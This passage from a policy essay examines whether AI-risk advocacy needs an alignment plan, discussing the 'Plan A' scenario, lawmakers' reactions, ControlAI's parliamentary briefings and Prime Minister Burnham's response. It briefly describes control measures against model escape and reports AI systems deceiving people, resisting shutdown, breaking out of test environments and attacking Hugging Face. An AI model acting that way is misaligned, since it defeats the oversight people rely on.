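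The other leading companies haven't gone further. Google DeepMind published a long account of its approach in April 2025, with Rohin Shah as lead author. It focuses on AI up to roughly the level of the most skilled 1% of adults and presents a research roadmap with many open problems. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argues that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that made OpenAI pause some of its training in August. That claim is about Anthropic's current models, and Evan Hubinger has admitted that the company has no concrete plan for superintelligent ones.

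None of the three companies has said that its approach would work for superintelligence, and OpenAI's leaders now doubt that alignment alone would be enough. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they ask AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. They argue that even if an AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

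If OpenAI is right, then even if researchers found an alignment method that works, people would still need a policy plan to limit how much smarter than people AI could get. This weakens the case for waiting for an alignment plan before warning the public. OpenAI has only the beginning of a policy plan. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, and what would happen to a company that didn't.

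### Plan A, step by step

Kokotajlo and five colleagues had tried to answer questions like these in July. *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit Kokotajlo leads, presents Plan A as a year-by-year story running to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on the details. The American government in the story makes only good decisions, but everyone else behaves as the authors think they really would, including by trying to cheat.

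The story centers on a deal between the United States and China in 2029. American officials are convinced that AI is getting out of control, but they can't slow down alone because China would carry on and overtake them. China has similar fears and is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal is meant to be safe to sign even with a partner who cheats whenever possible.

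Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains how this would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could send inspectors and allow sales only to licensed customers. They would then look for chips that companies already own. Most are in data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records would lead to many of the others. The plan estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them. Both governments would move the chips to licensed data centers and install equipment that lets each side see what the other is doing. Alexander says the equipment would take one or two years to develop.

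For a country with ten million chips, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000, which it could use to secretly train a military AI. By the plan's calculations, a hidden project of that relative size would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. This is one reason the slowdown is not meant to last indefinitely. Another is that arms control agreements tend to fall apart. Alexander mentions the Iran nuclear deal and New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in 2026. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university laboratory can train a dangerous AI, nobody can verify compliance.

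The two countries therefore agree on a pace instead of stopping, by setting a ceiling on how capable AI systems can be and raising it together. Existing companies still train and sell AI, but they have to publish their research, so dozens of others catch up with the leaders. The countries also accept what the authors call mutually assured compute destruction. As the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin understands it, any of a handful of parties could shut down AI computing worldwide, but none could shut down only its rivals'.

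In the mid-2030s, they halt at AI systems about as capable as the best human experts, and they don't have to assume these systems are aligned. The data centers' outside connections are so slow that copying out an AI's weights (the billions of numbers that make it up) would take decades, and guards search everyone who leaves for USB drives. AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behavior and report it to people. Researchers also build misaligned systems on purpose, under very tight security, to find out whether they could escape. Alexander says none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why nobody builds one at this stage.

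Billions of these expert-level AI systems work on alignment, first to make themselves more trustworthy, then to find a method that would work for superintelligence. In the best case, they replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI that people can prove things about. Around 2040, once everyone is very confident in the result, governments give aligned AI systems the final say over a few dangerous matters, such as whether anyone can launch nuclear weapons in a coup, but keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence comes only after that. Alexander adds that if the AI systems asked for until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

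The years in between are supposed to be very pleasant. AI systems cure diseases and take over most office jobs, and Americans receive a dividend of $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million by 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Growth this fast is dangerous in its own right. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese would rise by a factor of 1.25 (2.5 ÷ 2) every year and be about nine times as large after ten years. In the plan, the two countries confine the fastest growth to special zones that both can inspect.

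Plan A is a policy plan and a positive vision, meant to buy time to find an alignment plan. A supplement describes how the alignment research might go, but leaves that work for someone to do later. In an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, a co-author agreed with a critic that it may be very hard to make AI systems good enough at philosophy to be trusted with philosophical questions, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. The hope is that many people with years of access to human-level AI "will (hopefully) make progress on this".

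### Plans to stop first

Two earlier policy plans put more weight on stopping. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) asks governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then to build international institutions that can prevent conflict over AI, and only then to develop powerful AI that people understand well enough to control. In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track chips, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI. The researchers acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

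The ControlAI and MIRI plans don't contain an alignment method either. They differ from Plan A mainly in how dangerous they assume it is to keep going. ControlAI and MIRI think people should stop well before superintelligence and find out how to proceed safely, while the AI Futures Project expects a long halt to collapse and wants expert-level AI working on alignment before it does. The disagreement is fairly amicable. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes a full shutdown, Plan S, among its alternatives, and when a commenter on its LessWrong announcement argued for something stricter, an author replied that a shutdown "might even be better than Plan A".

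The same commenter objected that Plan A concentrates on giant data centers and makes research public, so someone could discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce a superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter wanted security clearances for researchers and penalties for sharing discoveries. The authors replied that they do try to slow the search for better algorithms, partly by making research public, which gives companies less reason to look for discoveries they can't keep to themselves. They also feared that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether a safety argument is good.

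A campaigner with a slogan never has to answer these questions. A policy plan detailed enough to address them also gives people who agree about the danger something to disagree about.

### Why publish something so unlikely

In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced Plan A, calling it the "least bad plan we currently know of". They don't expect governments to adopt it. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, the group gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of adoption and thinks a risk of catastrophe of about 15% would remain even then.

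They say they wrote a story because doing so exposes bad ideas. They think most AI policies look worse once someone tries to describe, year by year, a believable world in which the policy succeeds. People rarely try this because it would be embarrassing to do for their own proposal and would take a lot of work to do for a rival's.

Alexander gives three more reasons. The first is that nobody else says where things should end up. People suggest slightly more regulation, slightly less, or reacting to events, but regulators need to know what they are aiming for. The second is that Plan A gives voters a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a retraining program or a ban on data centers, voters can ask where it leads and whether that is at least as good as Plan A. The third is Milton Friedman's point that people with a plan ready have an advantage in a crisis, which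 is similar to Kingdon's idea of a policy window.

The argument about a floor depends on people comparing proposals by their outcomes. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey didn't seem to need that comparison, since they backed safety standards by huge margins without being told what the standards would lead to. The argument probably works better on officials and experts, who have to defend a proposal against questions. The argument about a crisis is stronger, because a government in a hurry doesn't have time to write a dozen supplements on chip inspection.

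Alexander also answers people who don't want to give up the benefits of AI. He thinks superintelligence is close enough that even a slowdown would bring faster growth than most optimists expect from full speed. He describes the choice as one between nanobots eating the solar system in 2033 and cures for cancer in 2035. The cures are a far more attractive offer than merely avoiding disaster, but only to someone who already believes AI could produce either the nanobots or the cures.

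### What people objected to

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, collected dozens of responses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He sympathizes with the plan but does not endorse it. His selection comes mostly from people who argue about AI online, so it provides little evidence of what the general public thinks. It is still the best record of how people who had heard warnings about AI risk many times responded once they saw a plan.

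The loudest objection, in his view, was that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so there is nothing to slow down. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that the whole thing seemed so implausible that he didn't know where to start, and described a chasm between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like him who don't. Other critics doubted that either government would agree to the deal, disliked the controls, or thought the plan was too weak.

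The table sorts the main objections by whether a proven method for aligning superintelligence would answer them.

| Objection to Plan A | Would an alignment method answer it? |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is not coming soon | No, because the critic sees no danger to remove |
| The United States or China would never agree | Partly, because there would be less need for a deal, but each would still fear the other getting there first |
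| Slowing down would delay useful inventions | Mostly, because the main reason to slow down would be gone |
| Controls on computing are authoritarian | Partly, because governments would need fewer controls, but someone would still have to stop a few people from commanding all the superintelligences |
| Alignment is too hard for this plan, so everyone should stop | Yes |
| Nobody should make large sacrifices before there is a clear solution | Yes |

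The last row is nearly identical to the claim made in the 2023 exchange. Maxwell Tabarrok, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, complained that the best anyone could offer was still to pause and work out what to do. He argued that people who don't yet know what to do can't justify a worldwide slowdown or expect other countries to accept one. He also asked what researchers could have learned about making a 2026 model safe if everyone had paused in 2023.

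Tabarrok says he rejects a slowdown because there is no solution. But he also thinks that alignment has made good progress alongside AI's capabilities, and that companies will keep working on it because customers want products that behave well. Someone who believes this has little reason to be alarmed. An alignment plan would remove his stated objection but leave his other one, that markets would take care of the problem anyway.

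Ramez Naam's objection looks more like solution aversion. He granted that the proposals were well-intentioned but called them a recipe for authoritarianism, and said they violated the spirit of the constitutional protections for speech and against unreasonable searches. He also called the threat made up, though he said evidence of a rapid takeoff and loss of control would change his mind. Mowshowitz noticed that people who equate limits on computing with dictatorship are very often the same people who doubt that superintelligence is near. He suspects that some of them doubt it because they dislike what would follow. This is possible, but the doubt could easily come first, since controls on computing look tyrannical if the danger is imaginary. Campbell and Kay could tell the difference because they randomly assigned which remedy people read about, and nobody did that here.

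Skeptics complained that Plan A would delay useful progress, and so did accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that if AI turns out to be merely useful, slowing it would make the world worse for no reason and weaken the best remedy for other problems, such as falling birth rates. Semafor quotes Kokotajlo's reply to this kind of criticism: "We're not exactly de-growthers". Mowshowitz concedes that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how likely the warning is to be true, and the plan provides very little evidence about that.

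### Too strange for politicians

Some readers who accepted the danger worried about how the document would look to everyone else. Charlie Bullock liked it but joked about a community that communicates important policy through "structurally postmodern medium-form fiction writing". One forum reader thought it read like science fiction whose author kept postponing the AI takeover to leave room for plot twists. Another critic said it glossed over relations with China as though both governments would defer to the authors' "superior understanding of forum lore".

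The authors expected this reaction. Alexander reports that they moved the later chapters about space to an epilogue and a supplement because they thought a discussion of what kind of auction should allocate galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. They kept the $1.6 million dividend because they think their numbers are true. That is an odd choice if the aim is to reassure policymakers, and Mowshowitz agrees that more modest growth would probably have made the scenario easier to spread.

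The plan's detail also drew criticism that had little to do with the main proposal. Kyle Corbitt couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers in their country in 2030. Richard Ngo, who had helped the authors improve the plan, complained that readers couldn't tell which events were recommendations and which were included for realism. He also wanted the authors to remove the dates, because he thought people would argue about 2040 and ignore everything else. Mowshowitz replied, probably correctly, that critics would then have mocked the authors for leaving the dates out.

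Most people never reached the details. Mowshowitz predicted that readers would reduce Plan A to five points: slow AI down, make a deal with China, monitor the chips, hold one another's computing hostage, and expect everything to happen very quickly anyway. He quotes an even shorter version from a journalist at Axios, "slow everything down". To readers who see only that, a 15-year policy plan is just a demand, and the supplements can't persuade them. The plan's details are useful mainly for answering follow-up questions.

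The exchange with Tabarrok shows how this can go wrong. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, pointed out that they recommend scaling up to expert-level AI fairly quickly and pausing only then, and asked whether Tabarrok had read the scenario. Tabarrok answered that its first recommendation was still to buy time. Both points were correct, but neither person seems to have persuaded the other.

### Whether the plan changed anyone's mind

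The praise came mostly from people who were already worried. Of the short endorsements and comments that Mowshowitz collected near the start of his survey, three are by people who co-wrote the plan. Other admirers include Buck Shlegeris, who called it the best summary of the possible plans for preventing catastrophe, and Steven Adler, who challenged critics to write a better one. Nate Soares called it "the best concrete vision of a positive future I've ever seen spelled out" but doesn't think it would work, because he expects people and AI systems researching alignment together to converge on wrong answers. He hopes the attempt would produce enough alarming evidence to push world leaders into a full shutdown, which MIRI has campaigned for all along.

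Andy Masley's reaction is a better test, because he says he has no idea how hard alignment is or how much AI will change the economy. After reviewing an early draft, he was surprised by how hard it was to find flaws in the conclusions once he granted the assumptions, but he remained just as unsure about the assumptions. This is roughly what one would expect from a good policy plan, which can convince people that a response to the danger is possible without convincing them that the danger is real.

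Plan A had a different kind of effect on Alexander, who helped write it. He writes that he had been close to despair for a year or two, because an uncontrolled race looked likely to end in oligarchy or extinction and stopping technological progress has historically been one of the worst possible bets. Plan A feels to him like the best hope of doing something good. He isn't a neutral witness, but his despair is what Witte's model predicts for someone who fears a threat and sees no remedy. A believable way of getting an alignment plan was enough to make him feel better, even though no such plan existed yet.

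Buterin's response may be the most useful to advocates. He would join the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology. If he were confident that superintelligence was coming around 2030, he would be closer to the authors, whose plan he finds naive but less naive than having none. Because he is unsure which is true, he suggests that both sides agree now on a list of triggers, such as a terrible pandemic or unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. Skeptics and people worried about AI could both accept this because each group expects events to prove it right.

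This would let advocates build support for action before they had convinced people that the risk is real. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but doubts anyone would keep the bargain, since AI developers have already rushed past many supposed red lines. A law that took effect automatically would be harder to ignore than a promise to be open-minded, but skeptics would be slower to vote for it.

One organization published a warning, *AI 2027*, in 2025 and a plan in 2026, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. A common complaint about the warning was that it described two possible futures without saying what anyone should do. Axios' *First look* (2026), published the day the plan came out, reports that the warning had drawn wide attention from researchers and the media and that Vice President J.D. Vance had read it. Semafor also covered the plan and Lawfare interviewed Kokotajlo about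 it, but no comparably senior official has said publicly that the plan changed his or her mind. This doesn't prove that plans attract less attention, because the warning has had a year longer to spread and was more of a surprise. But it does make it hard to argue that officials weren't listening because there was no plan.

### Pieces of the plan

Some people took up only parts of Plan A. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI and doesn't agree with all of the plan, loved the idea of making research more transparent and spreading access to it. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Total research transparency would be nice*, is about the same part. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that companies could raise once they had shown that their safeguards were adequate. These limits look a lot like Plan A's moving ceiling, though OpenAI's leaders could have arrived at the idea independently, since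 the company had spent the autumn dealing with agents that broke out of their test environments. Plan A's supplements might still matter, because the biggest gaps in OpenAI's proposal are about inspection and enforcement, and the AI Futures Project has already written at length about both.

The attack on Hugging Face, the kind of crisis Alexander had in mind, happened the same month Plan A came out. On September 30, Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee. His five-minute statement, recorded in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), didn't mention Plan A, a treaty with China or the year 2040. He said that companies were handing AI research over to AI systems and getting worse at noticing misalignment, and that the science of alignment was "very new and underdeveloped".

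He then asked for much more transparency, because OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents, with six days on its premises. He also asked for computing power to be moved away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for research and development, and Kokotajlo suggested that using something like 10% instead would slow the race and leave more for safety work and cheaper products. He told the senators they could check whether companies were really slowing down, as the companies had said they wanted to, by looking for a visible drop in the pace of their progress toward automated research.

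Both requests fit Plan A, and Congress could act on either without China. Plan A was the most detailed plan anyone had written for superintelligence, but its author used his five minutes with the people who might carry it out to give a warning and make the two requests.

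## What happened when advocates briefed lawmakers

Lawmakers may need a plan more than the public does. A worried voter can sign a petition and leave the details to others, but a legislator has to vote for something and may have to help draft it. If warnings fail without a plan, that should be easiest to see when advocates brief lawmakers.

The most detailed record comes from ControlAI's campaign in Britain. Leticia García Martínez, one of the group's policy advisers, has written two accounts of the briefings she gave. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers late 2024 to May 2025, and *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* continues to February 2026.

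### Getting a meeting

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, which was slow, and then contacted others without an introduction. She kept writing to people who hadn't answered, and says that nobody got angry and some thanked her. At the end of meetings, she tried to ask which colleague might be interested next. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff alone. About 42% were for members of the House of Commons, 35% for members of the House of Lords, and the rest for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

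Many lawmakers accepted briefings because they had nobody else to ask. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians in her first round were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks. Several told her that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. This fits Alfour's view that most politicians have never heard the warning.

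She opened by handing over the one-sentence statement from 2023 and its list of signatories, rather than by claiming that AI might cause extinction. That claim would lead a listener to ask how, and she didn't think a campaigner had the authority to answer convincingly. Some parliamentarians were surprised to find the heads of AI companies on the list, and she used their surprise to explain what those people were worried about. To describe how developers train AI, she recommends "grown, not built", a phrase lawmakers can easily repeat to others. She compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show that their products are safe before anyone uses them. She also brought newspaper articles and a YouGov poll, done with ControlAI, in which 87% of Britons supported requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release.

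The advocates' pitch included the lack of an alignment plan. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down, no engineer programmed them to, and that leading experts don't know how to prevent this behavior.

García Martínez then asked each parliamentarian to publicly back ControlAI's statement. Staff and MPs who saw it early on all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She sometimes believed them, but ControlAI kept the word.

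### What lawmakers asked in return

Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian could go home "very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez has since tried to mention possible next steps earlier in conversations, so that the subject doesn't seem discouraging or irrelevant.

The parliamentarian shared the 2023 commenter's complaint that convincing people isn't enough, but this version is much easier to satisfy. The parliamentarian wanted an action that a single legislator could take, such as asking a minister a question or signing a statement. A technical method for aligning superintelligence would not have supplied one.

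The common objections García Martínez describes are also about things other than the lack of an alignment plan. One staffer thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" Some parliamentarians suspected that company heads were exaggerating AI's power to attract investment. Another was sure that if a company built something too dangerous, its board would stop it. The survey respondents who expected humans to keep AI under control had a similar view.

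Some people thought the task was hopeless, which was the reaction closest to what the plan-first side predicts. They asked how governments could manage something as powerful as AI when governments hadn't even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. García Martínez replies that this is why governments should act before companies release the technology. Her answer explains why governments should hurry, but it doesn't show that they would succeed. Someone with this doubt needs to hear how inspectors could enforce a rule, which belongs in a policy plan.

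Lawmakers may be starting to ask for policy proposals. In the LessWrong discussion of *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, one reader sensed that "serious people are now also demanding proposals and solutions". Another, who used to work in policy, replied that getting AI onto the agenda can be a success when so much is still uncertain. ControlAI first asked for binding regulation, but as its audience learned more, it began to argue for prohibiting superintelligence. García Martínez says an international prohibition will need "credible pathways" to an effective agreement. A short statement was enough at first, but lawmakers who go further will need a policy plan.

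### How many signed

In the first round, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly. Later totals look much better. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports 125 supporters from more than 160 meetings by May 5, 2026.

| Date | Meetings or lawmakers met | Public supporters | Supporters per 100 meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
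| May 2025 | Over 70 lawmakers | About 1 in 3 of those met | About 33 |
| February 2026 | 140 introductory briefings | Over 100 | About 71 |
| May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 | About 78 |

The last two rates overstate how persuasive the briefings were, because some people signed by email or before their meeting. Leaving those people out, lgonza puts the success rate at 48.5%. If that rate applied to all 160 meetings, about 78 supporters signed because of a meeting and the other 47 did not. The first 70 meetings produced about 23 supporters, so the next 90 would have produced about 55, a success rate of around 60%. This estimate is rough because some people may have signed months after a briefing.

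Lawmakers became more willing to sign during those months even though nobody had found an alignment plan. García Martínez attributes this partly to sexualized deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. She also says the first ten supporters were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters introduced their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. Some later supporters may therefore have been following their colleagues more than responding to the argument.

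These rates all exclude lawmakers who never answered an email. Of the 125 supporters, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, were supporters.

The figures also come from people with a stake in them. lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. The two let ControlAI comment on a draft. ControlAI publishes the supporters' names, so anyone can check how many there are, but outsiders can't so easily check how many lawmakers heard the briefing and said no.

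lgonza compares the campaign with eight others in Britain. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won over 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI's rate was about 94 a year, for a much less familiar cause. The most successful campaign on the list was Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which called for a binding climate law in 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. The Big Ask had a specific law to demand, but it also had far more public pressure behind it and a problem with known remedies, so the comparison can't show how much the specific demand helped.

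ControlAI has repeated the approach abroad. In Canada, one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* lists more than 30 Canadian supporters. That is close to the rate in the first British round. The group says it has now briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti says this work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where people from ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute testified about superintelligence.

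### From signing to drafting

Lawmakers risk little by signing the British statement. They are asking the government to keep a promise it has already made, and "binding regulation" can mean almost anything. The Guardian covered the campaign when it passed 100 supporters in December 2025, and those supporters wanted quite different things. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith called for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence "until we know what we are dealing with and how to contain it". Steven Croft, the bishop of Oxford, wanted minimum testing standards and a watchdog for AI in the public sector.

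Goldsmith knew that nobody could contain a superintelligence and saw this as a reason to prohibit it. The 2023 commenter had expected that people who knew this would have nothing to support.

The government was unmoved. It replied that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*.

Some supporters did more than sign. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Fairfax called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and thanked ControlAI for helping to prepare the speech. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) reproduces it. Another speaker that day, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026*, complained that the government had stalled on the binding rules it had promised. The speaker's main worry was that companies didn't know what to prepare for, so a lawmaker can want a decision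 on AI regulation without being especially afraid of extinction.

In March 2026, Alex Sobel, an MP who supports ControlAI, worked with the group to table an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. This is the best test of whether lawmakers can draft legislation without an alignment plan. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or large numbers of lives. It would also require the minister to report on what could cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence.

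The amendment is a small policy plan that ministers could use without knowing how to align AI. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Even if all of them had signed ControlAI's statement, they would make up only about a quarter of the MPs who signed. Sobel may not have asked the others, but a skeptic would expect this drop if signing a statement is much easier than legislating. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

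ControlAI had also been talking mostly to people who weren't ministers. Backbenchers can ask questions and propose amendments, but ministers usually decide which bills pass. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies, and about one between a minister and ControlAI. Supporters kept pressing ministers. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a campaign that the Labour peer Luciana Berger led with ControlAI in July.

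### Members of Congress

American lawmakers have also found it easier to talk about the danger than to legislate. In mid-2026, Segerie counted 40 current members of Congress, about 7%, who had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). There had been a handful in early 2023.

He ranks policymakers on a scale that runs from hearing about the danger to acting on it. Someone at Level 0 at least knows that serious people are worried. He puts the 40 members' public remarks at Level 0 or 1, and counts only about three members at Level 3. His Level 3 examples, Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders, have all introduced bills. Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring companies to test their most advanced systems for scheming and loss of control before release, with penalties for those that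 don't.

Segerie says the number of members talking about the danger has doubled about every five and a half months, though he jokes that he wishes the trend were more solid. Growth from about five members to 40 over more than three years is three doublings, or one about every 13 months, so the faster rate can only describe part of the period.

A more ambitious bill appeared in June 2026. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would require developers of the most advanced AI to hire licensed outside auditors, who would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate and recommend changes. It didn't require companies to make those changes, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would.

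Obernolte and Trahan didn't need an alignment plan to write their proposal, because they left the technical question to auditors. If companies had to obey the auditors, an honest auditor who saw no adequate way to control a superintelligence would have to tell them not to build one. The law could then work much like a prohibition until somebody found a way, though auditors who depend on AI companies for business might be reluctant to go that far.

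Transformer expected the bill to fail for ordinary political reasons. Several AI safety groups opposed it because it would stop states from passing their own laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical too. People who agreed about the danger disagreed about the details, as they did with Plan A a month later. Transformer also profiled Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate who thought voters cared about existential risk from AI. She had published an unusually detailed agenda, although candidates can avoid such disagreements by staying vague.

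### A prime minister takes up the warning

AI was not one of Andy Burnham's priorities shortly before he became British prime minister in July 2026, according to Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question*. By September he was telling the United Nations that Britain could be an "honest broker" for global principles on the most advanced AI. Donald Trump had told the same meeting hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that Burnham's government still couldn't agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

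On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, had just warned him in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They were in effect telling him that nobody has an alignment plan, and he took this as a reason to speak up.

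*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four "guardrails" on which the Prime Minister wants international agreement. People should be able to make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. AI should be used for good purposes, such as science and medicine, and kept away from bad actors.

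The first guardrail is close to a definition of alignment. Burnham named the result he wants but didn't say how to achieve it or what would happen to a company that couldn't.

| Subject | What Burnham committed to | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| International agreement | Putting AI at the top of Britain's agenda as 2027 president of the G20, a group of major economies, and seeking a "Manchester Compact" | The text, how anyone would enforce it, and whether the United States and China would join |
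| Standards | Publishing proposals from the AI Security Institute before the next G20 meeting, in Miami | Whether companies would have to follow them |
| AI companies | Asking them to be transparent and offering to help evaluate their models | Any penalty for refusing |
| British law | Passing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | A dedicated AI bill, or a date for one |
| Government | A Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and another £500 million for AI testing and cyber defenses | How much of the money will go to preventing loss of control |
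| Superintelligence | The principle that humans must always keep control | Any pause, prohibition or limit on capabilities |

Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He did accept that governments might have to put safeguards in place before the G20 leaders meet in November 2027. His government plans to amend the cyber bill, but the announced amendment concerns whether the new rules should cover government services, not the emergency shutdown power that Sobel proposed.

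Burnham evidently believed the warning and gave it high priority even without an alignment plan. His commitments to act are much weaker, so the commenter could still be right about action. But they seem to be weak for political reasons. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants countries to agree on principles before Britain writes its own law. He already had proposals to consider, since a parliamentary committee had recommended comprehensive AI legislation in September. His government had responded to the committee ten days before he spoke, emphasizing the role of existing regulators.

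It is hard to say how much advocates influenced this. Burnham said his intervention came from conversations with the AI Security Institute, AI companies and other leaders. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by early May, but that was before he took over. Its supporters in Parliament may have made the subject safer to raise. Recent cyberattacks also added pressure to act. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and the week before Burnham spoke, an attack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. He thought AI had assisted that attack, and he told the committee that organizations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

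The institute that warned him grew out of earlier concern. Burnham credited Rishi Sunak, who set it up in 2023, the year he responded to the one-sentence statement about extinction. Nobody had an alignment plan then either, but because of Sunak's decision, a prime minister three years later had experts inside government whose warning he was prepared to believe.

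## Earlier warnings about the ozone layer, gene splicing and nuclear weapons

Politicians such as Burnham took up the warning about AI so recently that nobody knows how much they will do about it. Some older warnings about technology have a record long enough to show what plan existed when scientists raised the alarm, whom they persuaded, and when a solution arrived.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, once seemed like ideal chemicals. They don't burn or poison anyone, and companies used them to cool refrigerators, blow foam and push deodorant out of spray cans. In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in Nature on what happens to these gases afterwards. CFCs react with hardly anything near the ground, so they drift up over many years into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart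 and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

**Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂**

**ClO + O → Cl + O₂**

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged, so it can react with another ozone molecule. Ozone blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, so the damage would continue long after people stopped releasing them.

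The paper called for better estimates of how much chlorine the atmosphere could absorb but offered no remedy, and Rowland (1987) recalls that it passed "almost unnoticed". That September, he and Molina took five copies of a 150-page report to a meeting of the American Chemical Society, held a press conference, and had to distribute about 250 more copies over the next few weeks. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, write that the two chemists used the press conference to call for a boycott and ban of CFCs in products like hairspray. The demand may have helped them get attention, but talking to reporters instead of readers of Nature would also have helped.

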